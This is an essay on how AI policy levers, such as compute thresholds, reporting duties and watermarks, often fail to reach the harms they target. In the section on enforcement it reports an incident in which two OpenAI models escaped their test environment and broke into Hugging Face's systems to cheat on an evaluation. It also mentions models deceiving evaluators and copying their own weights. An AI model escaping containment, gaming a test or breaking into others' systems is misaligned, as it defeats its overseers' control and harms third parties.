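# The mismatch between AI policy levers and the harms they are meant to prevent

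## How a policy is supposed to reach a harm, and where the chain can break

Policies on artificial intelligence (AI) often act on something other than the harm that prompted them. A legislature worried about fake videos requires a mark in the file, and one worried about catastrophic weapons requires a report from anyone who trains a very large model. Whether fewer people get hurt depends on what happens between the requirement and the harm. Policies had this problem before AI. Suppose a town orders its schools to give every pupil an apple a day so that children fall ill less often. The schools comply and record every delivery, but the children throw the apples away. *Essence of Program Theory*, a textbook chapter on evaluating public programmes, uses a version of this example and adds that the apples may have been too small, unripe or overripe to do any good.

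A policy's lever is what it acts on directly. In the apple example the lever is the delivery of apples, and in AI policy it might be a reporting duty, a mark, an audit or an award of damages. The target harm is the injury that the policy's sponsors say it will prevent or reduce. The causal chain is the ordered steps by which the lever should reduce the harm. The apples must arrive and be fit to eat, the children must eat them, and the fruit must keep the children well. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "regulatory mismatch" for a proposal without a substantial likelihood of reducing the harm it targets. The idea goes back at least to 1982, when Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, wrote that regulation sometimes fails because the government has picked the wrong tool for the problem.

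### The five links

For most AI rules, the chain has five links, each of which someone could in principle estimate as a fraction. The fractions multiply, so one very weak link can make the whole chain weak even if the other four are strong.

Pathway share is the fraction of the target harm that arises in the way the policy assumes. A tax on AI computing, proposed as a climate measure, can reduce only the emissions that AI computing causes, which is why Guha and colleagues see strong reasons to prefer a general carbon tax. People tend to overestimate this share after a vivid disaster. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the recovery from Hurricane Katrina centred on the broken levee and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system, although depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths.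 The concept works less well when several causes produce a death together, as in this example, because the deaths do not divide neatly into shares and removing one cause might save everyone or no one.

Coverage is the fraction of that pathway that runs through people or products the rule binds. A law that applies to American AI companies does not reach an anonymous fraudster abroad who runs an open-weight model (whose trained parameters anyone can download) on a private machine. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) add the harder cases of autonomous AI systems and diffuse harms for which no single defendant is responsible.

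Compliance is the fraction of covered actors who change the conduct that matters, not just their paperwork. A company ordered to use differential privacy, a method that protects personal data by adding statistical noise, can satisfy the order with settings so loose that they protect nobody. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which on balance favours carefully designed AI taxes, concedes that firms may treat a tax as a price of doing business and continue the harmful practice. Compliance also depends heavily on what an inspector can see. A regulator can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review, but it is much harder to check whether the developer's internal safety practice matches its public promises. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that funding detection may do more than raising fines, because research on criminal deterrence finds that the certainty of being caught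 matters far more than the severity of the penalty.

Displacement is the fraction of blocked activity that moves to actors, tools or places the rule does not cover. If established chatbot companies must refuse certain requests and a rival is cheap to start, users may take those requests to the rival. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, describes firms that split a system into modules to stay under a regulatory threshold, or spread its functions across jurisdictions. The mechanism is plausible, but Paz's data concern engineering students who drop out of university, and the paper extends the findings to AI firms by analogy. It does not estimate how much activity moves.

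Residual harm is the fraction of interrupted attempts in which the harm still happens by other means. An employer that drops a biased screening program may go back to human recruiters, who have their own biases. This differs from displacement because the AI activity has stopped, even though the applicant still loses the job.

The 2023 debate over AI and bioweapons involved several of these links at once. In a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which named four potential pandemic pathogens and described how to obtain them. Press coverage followed, and then proposals to restrict, register or license large models. Guha and colleagues replied that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, that an adversary could turn to smaller or proprietary models, and that laboratories and suppliers of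 raw materials might be better points of control. Models have become far more capable since then, so the comparison with Wikipedia doesn't establish what a restriction would achieve today. Policymakers still need to ask how much a restriction would change what a determined person can do, given the other means available.

### Triggers and remedies

Most AI rules combine a trigger, the test that decides who must meet a duty, with a remedy, the duty itself. The two deserve separate scrutiny because a trigger only has to predict where the risk lies, so it can rely on a correlation, while a remedy must change a cause of the harm in order to reduce it.

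Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), describes a British style of regulation in which predicting harm is easy to distinguish from preventing it. Regulators score firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and allocate inspections by score, an approach that began with a 2005 government review called the Hampton Report. The score could be based on a firm's age or past fines, as long as those predict trouble. Scoring a factory does not make it safer, so any improvement has to come from the inspection.

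Statisticians similarly distinguish moderators from mediators, terms that the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss explained in a 1997 chapter that *Theory-Based Evaluation* (Rogers, 2007) revisits. A moderator is a characteristic, such as sex or regular attendance, that is associated with better or worse results. A mediator is the mechanism through which a cause produces its effect. A legislature can base a law's trigger on a moderator, but the remedy has to change a mediator to reduce the harm.

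Distinguishing a policy's trigger from its remedy helps rule out some bad arguments. Regulators can reasonably use the size of a training run to decide which developers must test their models, even if a large training run never injured anyone. The lack of injuries would be a serious objection to a law that only required training runs to stay small. Problems also arise when people treat a trigger as the remedy. Under the 80% rule in US employment guidance, selecting a protected group at less than 80% of the majority group's rate is prima facie evidence of disparate impact. The rule is a serviceable signal that someone should look closer. But Guha and colleagues report that many companies have made the ratio itself their goal, and that they commonly reach it by discarding data that correlate with the protected trait. They may be discarding the best predictor of who would do the job well.

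A trigger can also become less reliable over time. Once a duty depends on a measurable feature, firms have a reason to change that feature, and its correlation with risk weakens. A good trigger is therefore one that firms can't easily change without also lowering the risk.

### Theory failure and implementation failure

*Evaluative Research*, Edward Suchman's 1967 book, distinguishes two reasons why a harm may not have fallen after a policy has been in force for some time. Implementation failure means that the people in charge never put the intended activities into operation. Theory failure means that they carried out the activities as designed, but the activities did not have the desired effect.

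"In a sense, all policy is theory," wrote Weiss in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), because anyone who adopts a policy is betting that doing one thing will bring about another. Weiss's example was job training for disadvantaged young people, broken into steps. Training must be available somewhere they can get to, and they must hear of it, sign up and keep attending. The trainers must teach well, and the trainees must learn both the skills and the habits of work. They must then look for jobs, jobs with adequate pay must exist, employers must hire them, and they must stay. Any step can fail, and Weiss thought this explained why such programmes usually have such small benefits. In the best cases, the employment rate was perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among others. A celebrated San Diego welfare-to-work scheme showed a gain of about 6 percent after two years,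 and part of that had faded by the fifth year.

The two failures need different fixes. Sponsors can replace poor trainers, but better trainers will not help if there are no jobs, because the programme assumed that young people are out of work mainly for lack of skills and good habits. Sometimes both failures occur together. Weiss's 1997 chapter cites a programme that enlisted parents to prevent drug use among adolescents. Parents were hard to recruit, which more convenient sessions might have fixed. But the parents who did attend refused to believe that their children's friends used drugs, so they did not watch those friendships, and better attendance would not have changed that.

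The same holds for an AI reporting duty. If few companies file, the legislature can fund inspectors, clarify the form or raise the penalty. If every company files but nobody's conduct changes, stricter enforcement will not help. Of the five links, compliance usually fails because of poor implementation. A small pathway share, heavy displacement and high residual harm are faults in the theory, which more enforcement cannot fix. Poor coverage is a fault in the theory if the drafters drew the rule too narrowly, and a fault in implementation if the agency cannot reach the people the rule binds.

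It is not always clear whether a policy failed because of poor implementation or a mistaken theory. The textbook chapter counts uneaten apples as poor implementation. But Weiss held that a programme's mechanism is the response it produces in people, and on that view the uneaten apples look more like a mistake in the theory, since the planners assumed that children who are given apples will eat them. AI rules also depend on people's responses. A label, for example, works only if a viewer notices it and thinks differently. Rogers complained that many organisations still drew their theories as five boxes joined by unlabelled arrows, without explaining why one box should lead to the next. She also complained that some health campaigns still relied on the discredited idea that more knowledge changes attitudes and then behaviour. AI labels and disclosures rely on much the same assumption.

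### Why mismatches arise

Some mismatches come from careless drafting. But lawmakers also have understandable reasons to use a lever that affects the harm only indirectly: they can measure the lever, they know who controls it, or it is the only one that is politically feasible.

Kaminski argues that governments on both sides of the Atlantic have converged on risk regulation, meaning laws that measure and reduce a technology's risks while largely accepting them in exchange for its benefits. This approach works best on harms that can be quantified. An agency can set an acceptable level for a toxic chemical far more easily than it can tell a developer to make a system fair, and researchers have catalogued at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another. Regulators may overlook harms that are hard to quantify. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission,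 which declined to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Someone also has to decide how much unfairness is tolerable, and when technical experts set that level in a testing standard, voters may never learn that anyone made a choice.

Kaminski also criticizes risk regulation as "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Its practitioners try to fix a system so that it can be used, and seldom ask whether anyone should use it. When the use itself does the harm, that habit rules out the most direct lever before the analysis begins. Kaminski still allows that risk regulation may be a good enough fit for AI in many ways.

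Control by a known actor is the second attraction, and the primer by Curl and Rozenshtein is useful for seeing how it works. They sort AI policy by three questions. Why intervene? They list six kinds of harm: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic damage from automation, security threats and psychological injury. Where? They follow the supply chain through seven groups, from chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers to model developers, the businesses that deploy applications, the platforms around them, and end users. How to choose depends on seven design factors:

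- whether to prevent a harm or respond to it afterwards
- whether to strengthen defenders or weaken attackers
- how the measure affects the concentration of power
- how blunt it is
- whether anyone can enforce it
- who could avoid the harm most cheaply
- whether regulation is the right tool at all

The early stages of that supply chain are attractive to regulate because they involve only a few companies, which are easy to find. Nvidia holds 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and ASML supplies all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. But a restriction on chips affects medical research as well as weapons work. A rule further down the chain can target a particular use, but regulators then have far more people to watch. The primer describes these trade-offs but does not measure whether any given law reduced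 a harm.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that policy focuses too much on known actors. Current frameworks mostly leave risk management to the companies that build and deploy AI, and each company works on its own component. Making every component less hazardous may not reduce the number of people hurt, because many injuries come from how components, users and institutions interact. The essay proposes that policymakers start from the injury and work back to whoever could prevent it, including people outside the technology companies. Other scholars reply that the companies hold most of the expertise and resources, so making them responsible is the only realistic strategy. Both sides could be right about different harms. A developer can probably do more about a model's knowledge of pathogens than about how a school responds when a pupil is abused.

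Politics also narrows the choice of levers. State lawmakers in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, and the press calls them all "AI legislation" whatever harm they address. Some direct levers run into constitutional limits. Federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds. Guha and colleagues leave political feasibility largely out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that a policy's design may be imperfect because policymakers were trying to get something potentially useful into force under political constraints. That is a fair defence of a weak lever if it does some good. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it burdens honest people and gives everyone else the illusion of oversight.

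### Levers with other aims

The main objection to judging a lever only by whether it reduces its target harm is that it may serve other purposes too. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to publish an assessment of a project's effects before work begins, and Kaminski stresses that informing the public is a major purpose of that law. Requiring AI companies to register or report may be worthwhile for similar reasons. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a brief on the article by Guha and colleagues, calls misalignment "almost assured" when regulators lack good information about harms, risks and performance. On that view, a reporting duty that prevents no harm this year may give regulators the information they need to write a well-aimed rule later.

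Deterrence and norm-setting are also separate aims. A damages award comes too late to prevent the harm to the person who sues, but the prospect of paying one may make other companies more careful. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, California's and New York's frontier AI laws are beginning to serve as a national standard, although neither binds the whole country. A tax that leaves conduct unchanged still raises money, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* proposes spending on oversight and support for affected communities.

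So a lever should be judged separately against the harm its sponsors named and against each further aim, with evidence suited to that aim. For a reporting duty, that means asking whether a regulator reads the reports and ever acts differently because of them. Sponsors cannot fairly win votes by promising fewer injuries and then, when the injuries continue, say that the purpose was information all along. The aims can also conflict. Kaminski points out that a company may manage its risks less effectively if it knows it must expose that work to the public, so a disclosure rule can inform citizens and still leave the product a little less safe.

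## Training-compute thresholds and catastrophic misuse

Several governments use the amount of computation that went into training an AI model to decide whether its developer must test it, report on it and secure it. They mainly want to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack carried out with a model's help. The compute threshold only determines which developers have these duties, so whether it protects people depends on how many dangerous models fall below it and on what the duties make developers do.

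### How to count training compute

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A language model reads its training text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts the next token and about four more when the training software calculates the adjustment. Total training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens for a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token.

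Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure. It is nearly four times the European Union's threshold and less than half of California's.

Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand of these chips a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

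The formula does not specify which stages of training to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run, because later fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the compute and is hard to track once other companies modify a model. A recital of the EU AI Act instead counts all the compute a developer uses to improve the model before deployment, including for generating synthetic training data. The 1% figure predates the long reinforcement-learning runs behind today's reasoning models. Even in 2024, though, the later stages used little compute for what they achieved. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these stages can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

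### The thresholds and what they switch on

| Law | Threshold | What it switches on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notify the government of training, report on the security of the model's weights, share results of adversarial tests | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
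| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect January 2027 |

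The New York legislature first passed a version of its law that covered developers based partly on how much they spent on training. The governor's amendments replaced that test with California's revenue test, which is why the two state laws now look so similar.

None of the four forbids a training run. Under *Article 51* of the European Act, a model above 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities. The Commission is concerned about effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), so the threshold serves wider aims than preventing catastrophic misuse.

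Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks fall below that threshold but cannot rule out. Only two are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch labels speculative. The list stops at models from mid-2025, so the counts for both thresholds are minimums. Separately, Epoch AI names Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI expects more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030 and warns that regulators may then find that threshold hard to administer.

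Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Many developers do not publish the necessary details, so Epoch sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold, while the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

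### Does compute predict danger?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text, and better prediction tends to bring greater ability. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Because training costs rise with compute, the filter also exempts small companies. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm, and they would generally use more precise tests of capability to determine which safeguards a model needs.

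*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for any fixed threshold to work. Small models keep outperforming much larger ones, largely because developers have learned to choose better training data and train more efficiently. Hooker also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data, increase with scale but already occur in models far below either threshold.

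One of Hooker's examples is that Meta's Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. This example compares parameter counts, but the thresholds measure training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon 180B took about 4 × 10^24. Llama-3 8B therefore used about a fifth as much compute. That difference still supports Hooker's point, but it is much smaller than the difference in parameters.

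Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the thresholds' purpose. This fairly answers half of the criticism. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on testing, and the regulator can then relax its demands. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, there may be no later test to correct the mistake. Europe's power to designate individual models helps only if someone notices the model first. So the instability Hooker describes matters mostly when it lets dangerous models fall below the threshold.

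Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a top percentile of each year's models, combined with an index of several risk measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a model that can break into company networks remains just as dangerous after better models appear, unless the networks' defenses have improved, which a percentile doesn't measure.

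Hooker's case has grown stronger since 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their ability comes from computation after training, which none of the thresholds counts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, but still considers thresholds useful for a first screening. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains some of the larger model's ability, but the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the small model's total. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, something that takes 10^26 FLOP today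 would take 10^25 in between about seven months and two years.

The largest models have kept growing, so the European threshold also covers more and more models that nobody considers exceptional. The Commission can change the number without new legislation. Raising it would exempt harmless large models but would not help with dangerous small ones. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission put a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote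 that by April it still had not committed to an update, though tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. Ansari still listed 10^25 as the rule in force in September, and the Commission had announced no change by early December.

### Why a lower threshold would not help

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study by a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, tracks how large an open model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning. It uses public leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 models. The size needed for an average of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers sometimes tune their models to such tests, so practical usefulness may have improved less than the scores.

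Puri then broke documented campaigns of disinformation, fraud and other digital abuse into the text, images and audio each required, and estimated how much computation small models would need to produce them. Consumer hardware was enough for nearly all the campaigns. For comparison, Puri profiled five legitimate workloads: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer service calls, detecting spam and training a recommendation engine. Each needed more computation than any of the campaigns. A general limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block all five legitimate workloads too.

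These figures mostly concern the compute needed to run a model, whereas the legal thresholds count the compute needed to train one. Lowering a training threshold would also fail. Puri's models have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Training a dense 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the European threshold, and training Llama-3 8B took about a fourteenth of the threshold. To cover models like these, the EU would have to lower its threshold by a factor of ten or more. Many more developers would then have to evaluate their models for systemic risk, and the copies people have already downloaded would keep working.

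The evaluations would not find much to fix either. They would show that a small model can write a convincing message, which honest users want it to do. Puri points out that the script for a telephone fraud can sound very like the script for ordinary telemarketing. Size may not matter much for this kind of harm. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. If size matters little, compute is a poor predictor of this risk wherever a legislature sets the threshold.

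Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns. Puri also accepts that compute limits help against threats that worsen with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones.

### The case for thresholds in cyber and biological risk

Thresholds make more sense for harms that require rare abilities, because those abilities tend to appear first in the most advanced models. The best recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In December 2026 it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that the two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened company network in every run they completed, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. Anthropic's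 Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network only that April.

The test conditions favoured the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But these conditions matter more for estimating how much damage the models could do to a real company than for identifying which models acquired the ability first. A regulator who had examined only the newest models from a handful of developers would have found the ability. However, OpenAI does not publish its models' training compute, so the evidence links the ability to frontier models, but only by inference to the largest training runs.

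Biology is a harder case for a single threshold. A general model that could guide a novice through laboratory work would probably also appear first among the most advanced models, but specialised models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, use far less compute. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The revoked US order covered specialised models with a separate threshold of 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the EU and the two states did not copy it.

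### What a six-month lead is worth

Abilities do not stay exclusive to frontier models for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, estimates that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by about the middle of 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves, and no regulator can recall the copies. Barnett calls the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse, and notes that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

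A trigger that leads to good safeguards on closed models, but does nothing about open ones, therefore delays attackers' unrestricted access to a model of a given capability by about 200 days. Suppose that attackers with such access would cause $1 billion of damage a month (an invented figure). A delay of six and a half months avoids $6.5 billion of damage once. The damage then begins at the full rate unless defenders have used the time to fix weaknesses. If their fixes cut the damage by 30%, they save a further $300 million every month, and after about 22 months those savings exceed the value of the delay. Defenders face another such deadline with each new generation of models.

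A trigger is much more useful when it warns people who can act on the warning. Software companies can find and patch many flaws in six months, especially if they get early access to the same model. Defenders against a biological attack may need much longer. Puri notes that designing and deploying a bioweapon may be much easier than developing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population.

A threshold could provide more time if it also stopped dangerous open-weight releases. The EU does not exempt open models above 10^25 FLOP from its systemic-risk duties, so a developer might test such a model and decide from the results to keep the weights private. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from companies in China, and Europeans can download a file from abroad whether or not its developer has complied with European law. A follower may also need less compute than the leader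 did. At the rates Barnett cites, seven months of progress cuts the compute needed for the same ability to about half at the slow end and to less than a tenth at the fast end. A follower could therefore match a model trained above the threshold while staying below it.

### Counting companies instead of operations

If dangerous abilities appear first at a few rich developers, a law could use those developers' characteristics, instead of training FLOP, to decide whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The duties would apply to the company as a whole and would be triggered by something like its yearly spending on AI research and development.

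A company-based trigger solves several of the problems that have appeared since 2024. It covers the developer whether an ability came from pre-training, fine-tuning or long reasoning at run time. The duties can also extend to models that the company uses internally and never sells, and to the security of its research secrets, which belong to no single model. Accountants can measure spending at least as well as engineers can measure compute, although they would need rules about which spending counts as AI research.

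The approach would still miss a small team that gets unusually good results from a modest budget, and it would cover a company that spends heavily on harmless uses of AI. California and New York have in effect adopted a hybrid, since their main duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. Spending would predict catastrophic risk better than revenue does, because it is a better guide to what a developer can build. A well-funded laboratory with no product earns almost nothing, and a developer that gives its models away may earn little from them, even though nobody can undo their release.

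A company-based trigger is probably the better way to find the next dangerous cyber ability, but it would not make that ability harder to copy six months later. It also would not affect the small models in Puri's study, which are already widely available.

### What the duties do once they apply

An evaluation prevents harm only if a bad result changes what the developer does next. The EU requires providers to mitigate the systemic risks they find. California requires a large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework, which lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. The security duty has a more direct effect, because a thief who copies a model's weights also escapes every restriction the developer placed on its use. If open models will soon match an ability, though, securing the weights delays its misuse by roughly the same 200 days.

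No one has yet measured whether any of these duties has reduced injuries. The European enforcement powers are only four months old. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), or about one person for each model on Epoch's list, which is already out of date.

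An early test came in July 2026, shortly before those powers began. During an evaluation at OpenAI, two of its models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Evaluating a dangerous model can itself cause harm, so any duty to evaluate needs to include a duty to contain the model. The incident also raised doubts about reporting. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

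OpenAI may not have had a clear duty to report it. The Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it has already caused death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not clearly cover a model that escapes its test environment, deceives its evaluators or copies its own weights to an outside server, unless one of those harms follows. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's systems harms property or infringes data-protection rights, but a regulator should not have to rely on that argument to learn of the break-in.

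The definition leaves out many near misses. This is a serious gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because catastrophes are rare and regulators have to learn mostly from near misses. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap by asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies itself out. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law's provisions on stolen weights and loss of control apply only when someone has died or been injured.

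Compliance is also hard to check. In November 2026, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked for the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Relying on self-declaration weakens the compute threshold as well as the duties it triggers, because outside estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two. Most of these weaknesses are failures of implementation, which more staff, a better definition and independent checks could correct.

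Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result. The Commission also wants information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

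## Watermarks and labels against deception

The EU AI Act's rules for the largest models address catastrophes, while Article 50 addresses the more everyday problem that people often cannot tell whether a camera, a human author or a machine produced what they are looking at. Its lever is a mark on AI-generated content. The theory, as stated in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), is that the rules help people recognise such content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation".

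For watermarks and labels to work against deception, the tool that generates a picture or a text must mark it, and the file must keep the mark. A platform must then read the mark and show a label, and the viewer must notice the label and believe the content less. Even then, the harm decreases only if the viewer also acts differently.

### What the laws require

Article 50 requires providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems produce so that software can detect them as artificial. Deployers, the businesses and professionals who use those systems, must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The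 article also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines.

The duties have exceptions. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that providers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that deployers can disclose deepfakes in films, satire and other evidently artistic work in a way that does not spoil the work. Publishers do not have to label text if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Someone who posts a fake for personal, non-professional reasons is not a deployer, so the labelling duty does not cover many of the people who might spread a political fake.

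The duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). The marking duty has therefore covered every system for only a few days. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

Most of the technical detail is in a voluntary code of practice from June 2026. According to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the code adds no obligations to the Act and gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, providers who sign promise to mark content with both a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. They also promise a free way to detect their content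 and, by 2 February 2027, a shared method for working out which company's detector to use on a given file.

By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) had listed 103 signatories to the section on marking and 219 to the section on labelling. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have signed the marking section. xAI, Midjourney, Adobe and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs are not on the list, though Article 50 still binds them if they offer their systems in the EU.

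California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires AI providers with at least a million monthly users to offer a public tool that detects content generated by their own systems, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. China's rules are older and broader. Since September 2025, they have required every type of AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in its metadata, as Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan recount in *Implied Authenticity Effect*. China also penalises people who remove labels or mislabel human work as AI-generated.

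### How a watermark differs from metadata

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then software draws a token partly at random. A statistical watermark uses a secret key to control some of that randomness. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how this works in SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in every Claude model it has released since 2 August 2026.

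1. The model calculates its probabilities as usual.
2. The software draws several candidate tokens according to those probabilities.
3. The secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, gives each candidate a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
4. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins, and the winner goes into the text.
5. Later, someone with the key recalculates the number for each token in a passage and takes the average. Watermarked text has a higher average than other text.

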